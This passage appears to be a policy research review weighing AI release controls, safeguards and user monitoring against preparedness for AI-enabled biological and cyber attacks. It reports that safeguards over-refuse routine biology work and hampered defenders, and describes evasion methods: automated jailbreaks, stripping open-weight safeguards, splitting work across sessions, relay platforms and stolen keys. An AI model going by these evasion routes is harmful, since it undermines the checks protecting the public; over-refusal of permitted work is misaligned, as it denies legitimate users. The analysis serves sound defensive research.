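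Multiplying the table's rounded figures gives a rough estimate of 0.017 capable people a year who try an attack at baseline, or about one every 60 years, before allowing for those who would be caught. Just over half of them have doctorates in laboratory biology. With AI coaching, the estimate rises to 0.19 a year, or about one every five years, and nine in ten have no such doctorate. Nearly all of the added danger therefore comes from people with less training, who are also the least able to get around a release control by modifying an open-weight model themselves.

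Screening would also hinder non-experts most because, as Righetti notes, they have a less plausible cover story when ordering DNA. Release controls and screening would therefore largely stop the same people, and a government that had already done one well would gain less from adding the other. Neither would do as much against someone with a doctorate, laboratory access and a legitimate reason to place an order.

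In Righetti's model, response reduces deaths from all epidemics, including those that would happen without AI. A perfect release control would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year by reducing the total from 14,000 in the scenario with AI coaching to the baseline of 2,000. Halving the deaths from each epidemic would prevent 7,000 a year in the same scenario. If AI gave no help, it would still prevent 1,000 a year, while a release control would prevent none. A release control that removed only 60% of the added risk would prevent 7,200 deaths a year, and response would have to reduce deaths per epidemic by 51% to match it. We can't tell from the model whether that would be easier than making a release control 60% effective.

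Withholding a different capability may save the most lives. Righetti also considers an AI that can identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, either by discovering new ones or by combining sensitive results from published papers. Adding this capability to the coaching raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a 90% range from 3,000 to 984,000. If the central figure is right, withholding it would prevent 36,000 expected deaths a year, three times as many as withholding the coaching would prevent if the AI could not identify such viruses. Withholding it would also have to work the first time, because nobody can make the identity of a dangerous virus secret again once it is public.

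Much depends on the estimate of how many people would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a common view that people who want to kill on this scale rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI will give that expertise to people who have the motive. Righetti's figures don't follow that pattern exactly, because even in the scenario with AI coaching he assumes that capable people with doctorates try at five times the rate of capable graduates. If graduates became as likely to try as people with doctorates, the number of capable people trying each year would rise from 0.19 to about 0.72. Almost all of the increase would be due to AI, and the case for release controls would be much stronger.

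The experts Righetti interviewed mostly rejected the idea that one difficult step blocks every attack. Many preferred the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which each defence has holes and safety comes from stacking several. One defence can also strengthen another. For example, a model that reliably refused to help disguise DNA orders would make screening more effective.

### Surveys and models that reach beyond biology

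Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of dangers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. One category combined cyberattacks with the development and use of weapons, including chemical and biological ones. Another covered dangerous capabilities in general, such as weapons design and cyber-offence, whether the harm came from misuse, a system with the wrong goals or an accident.

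The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. In a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations" the chance was lower but still above 10%, as it was for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel therefore expected mitigation to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by roughly half at best, whereas FRI's respondents expected FRI's package to cut the risk of an epidemic by two-thirds.

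The two studies measure very different things, so their results are hard to reconcile. A catastrophe in the Delphi study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that did enough financial damage would qualify even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues also report the mean answer, which a few very high answers can raise, while FRI reports the median. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Because the experts rated the mitigations together, their answers don't show whether limiting access to a model would help more than hardening the systems it might attack.

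The panel gave most of the responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This doesn't show that the panel favored release controls, because governments also pay for hospitals and outbreak surveillance.

Economists would normally answer this question by comparing costs and benefits. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares them for voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding and procurement, and a mandatory rule. This could help a government decide how to screen DNA orders. To decide between screening and restricting AI models, the government would need a similar analysis of release controls that measured harm in the same way.

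*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to turn an AI model's test results into an estimate of risk. The researchers divide a scenario into parameters, choose an indicator of AI capability for each, and ask experts what value the parameter would take at different levels of capability. In principle, someone could use this method to compare release controls with preparedness measures in a cyberattack scenario. A release control would lower the level of capability that attackers can reach, and faster patching would lower the chance that an attack succeeds at a given level.

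This would require many expert judgements, and few people know both AI and the field under attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore supplements human experts with language models that play the part of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes an experiment which found that language models could give coherent and plausible estimates of cybersecurity risks. Some workshop participants were wary of the idea. Nobody has solved the problem of checking such estimates against reality, and comparing them with human estimates is of limited use when groups of humans disagree widely. For the Active Site trial, virologists' and superforecasters' forecasts for novices without AI differed almost fourfold.

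## How well, and for how long, do release controls keep AI help from attackers?

A release control can't prevent more harm than the AI help it withholds would have caused. How much it achieves depends on how useful a model would be to an attacker, how reliably the safeguards stop someone who asks for that help, and how soon an equivalent model becomes available without those safeguards. Researchers have some evidence on each point, though most of it comes from student participants, benchmark questions and models less capable than newer ones.

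### How much help there is to withhold

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of its kind, a laboratory trial by Active Site whose results most forecasters misjudged. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The organisers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured the help that a release control could withhold, but did not test how well safeguards withhold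 it.

In the trial, four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, this main result is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The trial's other measurements suggest a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains could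 multiply over a long project, but the trial gives no sign of this. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent steps would give almost a threefold gain overall, whereas the estimated gain for the core sequence in the same analysis was only 1.3-fold.

A study done entirely on computers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report accuracy of roughly 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those with AI, about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes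 per question.

The two studies' uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that a model's answer to a written question can be the finished product, while in a laboratory someone has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a participant could do well by passing on what a model wrote. The models in the Active Site trial frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a more skilled user might have got more out of the same tools.

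One exception in the computer study was a long virology design problem, on which novices with AI did no better than novices without it. The organisers had given both groups the most important scientific paper on the method, so there was less for AI to find. Zhang and colleagues also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this problem, which makes the result hard to rely on. If it holds, AI helped novices in the study mainly by finding published knowledge.

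These estimates imply a limit on how much harm a release control can prevent. The table applies them to the earlier invented example, changing only the uplift. In that example, half of all attempts had AI help and a better response cut harm by 30%.

| How much likelier AI makes success | Origin of the figure | Harm a perfect control would remove | Share of AI-assisted attackers a control must stop to match the response |
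|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | 17% | Cannot match it |
| 2.6 times | Hong and colleagues, top of the range | 45% | 67% |
| 3.4 times | Zhang and colleagues, if accuracy carried over fully to an attack | 55% | 55% |
| 4 times | Invented example | 60% | 50% |

If the trial's central estimate is right, a fairly modest improvement in response would do more good than even a control that stopped every AI-assisted attacker. If the higher estimates are right, a control could do as much good as that improvement while letting through a third or more of those attackers.

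These ceilings may already be too low. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help too. No known trial has repeated it with models from 2026, and no known laboratory trial has tested trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

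### How often safeguards stop a request

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The paper concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the 89.6% counts anyone who didn't mention a refusal, and some of the questions came from general science benchmarks that a developer would want its model to answer. The models also date from 2025.

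*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent and more deliberate test of safeguards. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reports that its automated attacks succeeded on 60% of biological tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 26% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The laboratory trained a model specifically for these attacks, which a novice could not do, so the rates are weak evidence of how an untrained person would fare. They do show that safeguards differ considerably between companies whose models are otherwise close competitors, and an attacker who is free to choose will look for the weaker ones.

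An attacker would usually need many answers, so 60% should not go straight into the formula as if the safeguards stopped 40% of attackers. If a project required ten answers and each had an independent 60% chance of getting through, all ten would get through only 0.6% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because an attacker can try again and because one jailbreak may work on many questions. That is why OpenAI has offered rewards to biosecurity testers who find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a set of dangerous questions. A more useful measure of a safeguard would be how many hours of skilled work it takes to find such a jailbreak and how long the jailbreak works before the developer blocks it.

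Safeguards can also block legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on routine biological tasks and disguised dangerous requests. The models missed many of the disguised threats and refused a substantial share of the routine tasks. Providers' filters let only a fraction of requests reach the stage where an agent could reason about them. At that stage, agents sometimes recognised threats that the filters had missed.

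A stricter filter would block more researchers and might still let a well-disguised request through. Refusals can also hamper defenders. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the AI platform Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack.

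One option is to vet users, which would let a company refuse the public more often without stopping legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, also prefers managed access to blanket prohibitions and points to existing arrangements for sharing human genome data. The control would then depend on how well the company checks identities and how well its customers protect their accounts.

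### How long withholding lasts

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can give the same help. Estimates of the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, range from a few months to a year. The research institute Epoch AI put it at about four months in May 2026, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a newsletter article on biosecurity, gives an older average of roughly three months. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a report of tests by the Financial Times, gives a historical range of six to 12 months.

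None of these figures is specific to biological attacks, and the lag may vary from one skill to another. Guerra's team at RAND found the capabilities of the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says the model trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models overall but beats some advanced closed models at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. A developer's claims about its own product deserve some caution, but an attacker needs only one model that is good enough at the relevant task, even if it is weaker overall.

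Even on the longest estimate of their lag, open-weight models had caught up with the closed models used in the Active Site trial by late summer 2026. Release controls can therefore no longer withhold the help that the trial measured, only what newer closed models add to it. A new trial should give its comparison group the best open-weight model as well as the internet.

The lag also limits how many deaths a control can prevent. In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If developers withheld that coaching from everyone for four months, they would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths, and seven months would prevent about 7,000. That benefit would come only once, whereas halving the deaths from each epidemic would prevent 7,000 expected deaths in every year that attackers had the coaching.

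Developers can, however, repeat the delay with each new generation of models. While this worked, attackers would stay several months behind the frontier, though they would still get each capability eventually. The yearly benefit would depend on how much more dangerous the newest models were than those from a few months earlier. It would be large if one generation brought a sudden jump, such as the ability to identify new pandemic viruses, and small if danger rose slowly.

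Delay is also worth more if defenders use the time to prepare. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, and four to seven months is a short one. RAND (2026) sets out a strategy with nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks, but cautions that some will take years to build, test and put into use. A delay of a few months can help finish a defence that is nearly ready, but it can't replace one that nobody has started.

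The lag depends partly on what the developers of open-weight models decide to publish. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) sets out one way to make that decision. The company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

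Few developers thoroughly test for the particular risks of open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four practices for evaluating these risks and reviews 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for one family and none for most of the others.

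Testing against existing models can also lead a developer to underestimate the danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with 12 open models on biological tests and rates its effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited. The comparison is relevant because an attacker could use any of the 12 instead, but Bengio and colleagues' objection that small marginal risks accumulate applies to it. Beam's developer also asked the models the knowledge questions in a single turn and without tools, so the scores don't measure what a persistent user with tools could obtain.

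### Whether safeguards can survive in an open-weight model

A short lag matters much more because safeguards are currently easy to remove once a developer publishes a model's weights. Guerra describes tampering with the models in RAND's study as "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. The creator of the software that the newspaper used says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4, a newer model, within 90 minutes of its release.

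He also says that people have used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large numbers, and one person can download many files for harmless reasons. Still, sharing altered models, which Tse and colleagues warned could extend the danger to less capable actors, already appears to be common. For a lone attacker, the main remaining barrier is the cost of running the largest models.

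Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering. They usually measure success by how much hostile fine-tuning a model can withstand before the dangerous ability returns. One promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the dangerous ability, which often takes much more computing power than undoing a trained refusal.

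The evidence on filtering pretraining data is mixed. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) reported tests of filtering on protein models, which are smaller than chatbots and learn mainly from biological data. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. Some developers have used filtering to justify publishing weights. On this evidence, that justification is weak unless they also test how quickly fine-tuning reverses the effects of filtering.

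AI agents that write software can make it easier to undo an open model's safeguards. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes experiments in which they did so for Evo 2, a biological model. The researchers think Evo 2 probably poses little risk even without its safeguards, because other public models already outperform it. The finding matters more for future models, since the computing power used to train leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year. It also gives developers of hosted coding agents a reason to restrict help with such tampering, because the agents' safeguards partly determine how well an open model's safeguards hold.

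The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an agent can supply the engineering skill, tamper resistance depends on how much money an attacker must spend. The extra cost could still deter a lone attacker but would do little against a well-funded group. Guerra thinks it is unclear whether full tamper resistance will ever be achieved, and adds that closed models can be tampered with too.

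### What the low misuse of restricted models can show

If release controls work, the most tightly controlled models should turn up less often in records of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports this pattern in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The people behind them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which were among its most capable. That case was illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers without permission).

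The contrast may mean that the restrictions worked, but there are several other possible explanations. Fewer people had access to the restricted models, and for less time. Anthropic publicised Mythos's capabilities in April 2026, four months after the period began. With so few users, the restricted models would appear in few cases even if their safeguards were no better than those of other models.

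Without knowing each model's share of use, outsiders can't tell whether an absence of misuse cases involving restricted models is surprising. Suppose a company describes 20 cases of misuse, and misuse is equally common per hour of use on all its models. If the restricted models make up 5% of use, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 cases involves them. If they make up 20%, the chance is about 1%.

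The models also had different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos has protections that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those protections, rather than the limits on who could use the model, may explain the result, and a company could apply similar protections to a model with many more users.

The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and it presents the most notable and novel cases rather than a complete or typical sample. The absence of cases involving the restricted models would be more convincing if Anthropic monitored those models more closely, and less convincing if attackers took more care to hide their use of them.

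Attackers may also not have needed the restricted models. A suspected Russian espionage group used less restricted ones to target more than 20 organisations, and criminals used them to get from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. People who can already do this have little reason to seek access to a more closely guarded model. The record is therefore also consistent with the restrictions having prevented nothing so far. They might still matter for an attack that only the most capable models could support, but the report contains no example of one.

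The single case of distillation deserves more weight than one case normally would, because one success could undo a control that had stopped every other attempt. Someone who copies a model's abilities into another model can use the copy without the original's filters or monitoring. If they also publish the copy's weights, the capability becomes available to everyone, perhaps well before an open-weight developer would have reached it independently.

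Attackers can also use stolen credentials. Anthropic describes criminals who stole the keys that let a company's software use AI services, then used one of them for roughly three weeks. They attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. Nothing indicates that this key gave access to a restricted model. But a thief who stole a vetted customer's key could gain that customer's permissions, and the provider would at first see only a trusted account. Checking customers only when they join does not protect against this, so vetted access also needs secure accounts and ongoing monitoring for unusual use.

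Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could remove the safeguards and work beyond the developer's view. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders, covering 31 of the more feasible ways to steal a model. By its estimate, a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Most estimates of the open-weight lag are that long or shorter, so a company that started only once it had a dangerous model might not finish securing it before an open-weight equivalent was available.

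## What does monitoring of AI users catch, and how soon?

When safeguards fail to stop a request, the provider of a hosted model may still catch the person who made it by monitoring use of the service. That prevents harm only if the provider acts before the attacker gets the help they need. Companies publish a fair amount about whom they catch, much less about how long it took, and almost nothing that would show how many they miss.

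### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, which is software that checks requests and answers as they pass and either blocks them or flags the account for review. Some companies also use probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal calculations instead of its words.

People then have to review the flags, because misuse is so rare that most flags are false. Suppose 100 of a million users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Investigators narrow down the flagged accounts by reading more of each account's history and working out who the user seems to be. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave, and DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious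 activity across its models.

Investigators also look for other accounts that belong to the same people, using clues such as shared internet addresses. In a set of cases published in September 2026, Anthropic describes a team of Russian freelancers writing software for a swarm of attack drones. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers to catch similar use, and may pass its findings to other companies or the authorities. Some investigations start with a tip instead of a flag. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

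All this depends on having records to read, and some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. A classifier may still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't review the conversations later.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, so the 832 are neither all the accounts banned in that year nor a random sample of them.

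Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The score adds these components instead of multiplying them, so someone who had built working malware but not yet attacked anyone would still get a meaningful score. It ranks cases by how much attention they deserve. It doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't estimate the chance that an attack would succeed.

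The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69% used the model to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

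The increase may mean that hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting serious intrusions, more of them would enter the sample even if the mix of people misusing its models had stayed the same. More thorough investigations would also find more evidence of impact, which raises scores. And because the scores depend partly on Anthropic's classifiers, a better classifier could give a higher score to an account that behaved as before.

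The share of accounts in the sample that were medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, which means the odds of an account being in that group grew by a factor of about 2.5. Better detection could explain the whole rise if it had made higher-risk accounts 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to lower-risk ones. That would be a big change from one half-year to the next, so detection probably explains only part of the rise, though no published figure confirms or rules this out.

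Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what users asked for. Attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. This support is limited because the figures come from the same selected accounts, and better detection of intrusions in progress would produce the same pattern. Guru and colleagues also don't report how long the accounts had been active when Anthropic banned them, so we can't tell whether monitoring has become faster.

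### Five biological cases

Anthropic published only five biological cases in September 2026, but they are more detailed. The company says it knows of no other private company that had previously published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons. All five cases involve working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain regions, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm.

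| What the user sought | What safeguards blocked | How it came to light, or why Anthropic acted | Known length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | All the grant requests | A classifier's block, then the link to a military institute | Not published |
| Help with research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Not the help given by two of the weakest models | Not published | Several weeks |
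| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Nothing | Account shared proxies with banned accounts | About an hour, on an account active for days |
| Catalogue of animal venoms and software to redesign them, with painkillers as a stated aim | Very little | Use from a banned region | Not published |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Very little | Use from a banned region | Not published, but included quarterly reports |

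The chikungunya case is the only one of the five in which a classifier clearly started the investigation. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, routing their traffic through the United States and using a zero-data-retention service to hide its content. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through zero-data-retention partners. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research. The operator also began sending biology questions to other companies' models.

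In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. It says its classifiers forced the researcher onto weaker models, but it describes no failed attempt to use a stronger one, so cost or habit might also explain the choice. The plan was at an early stage, but labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

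The orthopoxvirus application shows how much a stronger model can do before anyone reacts. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft the whole document, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The classifier allowed this because the proposal was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic built it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts for breaking its regional rules. The same conversations would not have broken those rules in a country Anthropic serves, and might have continued.

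None of these users resembles the small, untrained group in most forecasts of bioterrorism. Anthropic regards open statements of malicious intent as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and its classifiers should be best at stopping such people. But it doesn't say how many of them it has blocked or banned. The five cases therefore show mainly how hard it is to judge professionals whose work has both peaceful and military uses. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't do this alone, and that providers also need to vet users and retain some data.

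### A rocket test before the ban

The clearest case of late detection involved conventional weapons. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude instead of human software engineers to write the code that steers and stabilises a rocket. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

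Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal its purpose. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why, so at least one account still worked after the test. By the time of the ban, they had also built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

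The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* reports that the company said it banned the accounts as soon as it detected the activity. Anthropic has not published the date of the first misuse, so it is unclear how long the activity went undetected. The company found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into use. The ban may have slowed the group by taking away a tool it was using to diagnose the failed test. But because of the offline tools, the ban couldn't undo all the help the group had already received.

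Splitting a project into harmless-looking parts, as the group did, could also hide work in biology. But the group's project was a guided rocket, not a weapon of mass destruction, and classifiers for biology may be stricter than those the group faced. Anthropic says it has recently launched new classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

Time to detection is only slightly clearer in other cases. The drone team began its project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted by August, so the ban came after three and a half months at most. By then the team had loaded code onto real circuit boards. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, targeting 42 organisations and getting inside at least 14. Anthropic says it disrupted one propaganda network of fake news sites before it had built a real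 audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

Whether a few weeks is fast enough depends on the attack. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, criminals took login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Monitoring that takes weeks can't prevent a theft like that, though it may prevent the next one. A biological weapon would probably take months of work, which gives investigators more chances to catch it.

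If monitoring had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of catching a given attacker in any week, an attacker who needed help for four weeks would have an 81% chance of finishing before being caught. That chance would fall to 26% for an attacker who needed six months of help and 7% for one who needed a year. Monitoring should therefore work best against long projects, but much of that advantage disappears if investigators cannot connect a banned user's new account to the old one.

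### How much misuse goes unseen

Reports of bans include only the misuse that companies found. Nobody knows how much misuse takes place in total, so the share that companies catch is unknown.

Interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, suggest how much misuse a company could miss. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* describes a University of Cambridge study by the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members in 2025 and 2026. They said fighters had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to plan attacks and design explosives. They also said that foreign Islamic State trainers had introduced the tools from about 2023, supplied laptops, paid subscriptions and software to hide users' locations, and taught ways around the safeguards.

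If these reports are accurate, an armed group used several companies' models over a long period. But many of the central claims have no independent confirmation, and the study contains no records from the platforms. Companies may have banned some of the group's accounts without knowing who ran them. Juelich also cautions that the study can't establish whether AI made the group more effective, only that former members believed it did.

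A more systematic search can find some of what routine flags miss. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversary states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. The search covered only activity that the company could tie to those institutions.

Statisticians can estimate an unseen total by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a company's classifiers find 100 groups of attackers, outside tips identify 20, and five groups appear on both lists. The classifiers caught a quarter of the groups in the tips. If they also catch a quarter of all groups, there are about 400. A careful group is likely to escape both searches, so the true number would probably be higher.

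Companies could also test their own monitoring by paying people to imitate a misuse project over several weeks, without telling the investigators, and recording whether and when anyone noticed. That would measure the share of projects caught and the time to detection, at least for the kinds of misuse that testers think of.

### Passing on the warning signs

A ban by one company protects nobody else unless that company shares what it knows. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Anthropic told other AI companies about the chikungunya platform and about a network of deceptive dating apps that used several firms' models. Its reports on hacking include technical details, such as internet addresses, that others can use to recognise the same attackers.

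Companies also have a more regular channel for dealing with one kind of abuse, model copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to detect attempts to train other models on their models' answers. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, although OpenAI confirmed its own part. Copying takes customers and profit from these companies, so they have a strong reason to cooperate. They have less commercial reason to report a suspicious biologist, especially if they would have to admit that a safeguard failed.

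In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where United States government officials and company staff with security clearances would examine intelligence together, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies can see what users ask but often lack the secret intelligence that would explain why a particular institution or technique is worrying. Governments may have that intelligence but can't see the conversations. Hersman says existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computer systems and cleared staff to combine this intelligence with the companies' data, and that no established channel of this kind exists for biological risks.

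Several policy institutes have made related proposals, including a single federal point for information about AI risks. In August 2026 an industry group also announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). These are plans, so no results yet show how many attackers they would stop. A joint centre would also need companies and officials to trust each other. Hersman thinks trust fell after the government made Anthropic withdraw two models for more than two weeks in June 2026.

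Sharing could also help defenders outside the AI industry. In the toxin case, the researcher used Claude to help write progress reports for a state programme, so Anthropic saw work that governments might not otherwise have seen. A warning based on such information could arrive while a project was still being planned, whereas disease surveillance can detect an outbreak only after it has begun.

But a shared warning can spread a mistake. If one company wrongly flags a vaccine researcher and passes on the name, the researcher could lose access to every major model at once and come under investigation. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions from its public report because identifying them could expose them to harm. A joint centre would need rules on how much evidence a company must have before naming someone, and a way for people to challenge the information the centre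 holds about them.

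## Do attackers who are blocked move to other models or tools?

Some blocked attackers do switch. AI companies have described people who turned to another model, another account or human staff after a refusal or a ban. No known study measures how often this happens, so nobody knows what share of blocked attackers find equivalent help. The published cases do give some idea of who can switch easily and what gets in the way.

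### Four ways around a block

An attacker blocked by one provider can try another company's hosted model, run an open-weight model, return to the same model through a different account, or do the work without AI. AI companies can interfere with only some of these routes.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Which AI company can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Another hosted model | An account with a provider whose safeguards are weaker | The new provider |
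| An open-weight model | Hardware and some technical skill, or someone who supplies both | None, if the attacker runs it privately |
| The same model through another account | A false identity, a stolen access key or a reseller | The original provider |
| No AI | More time, skill or people | None |

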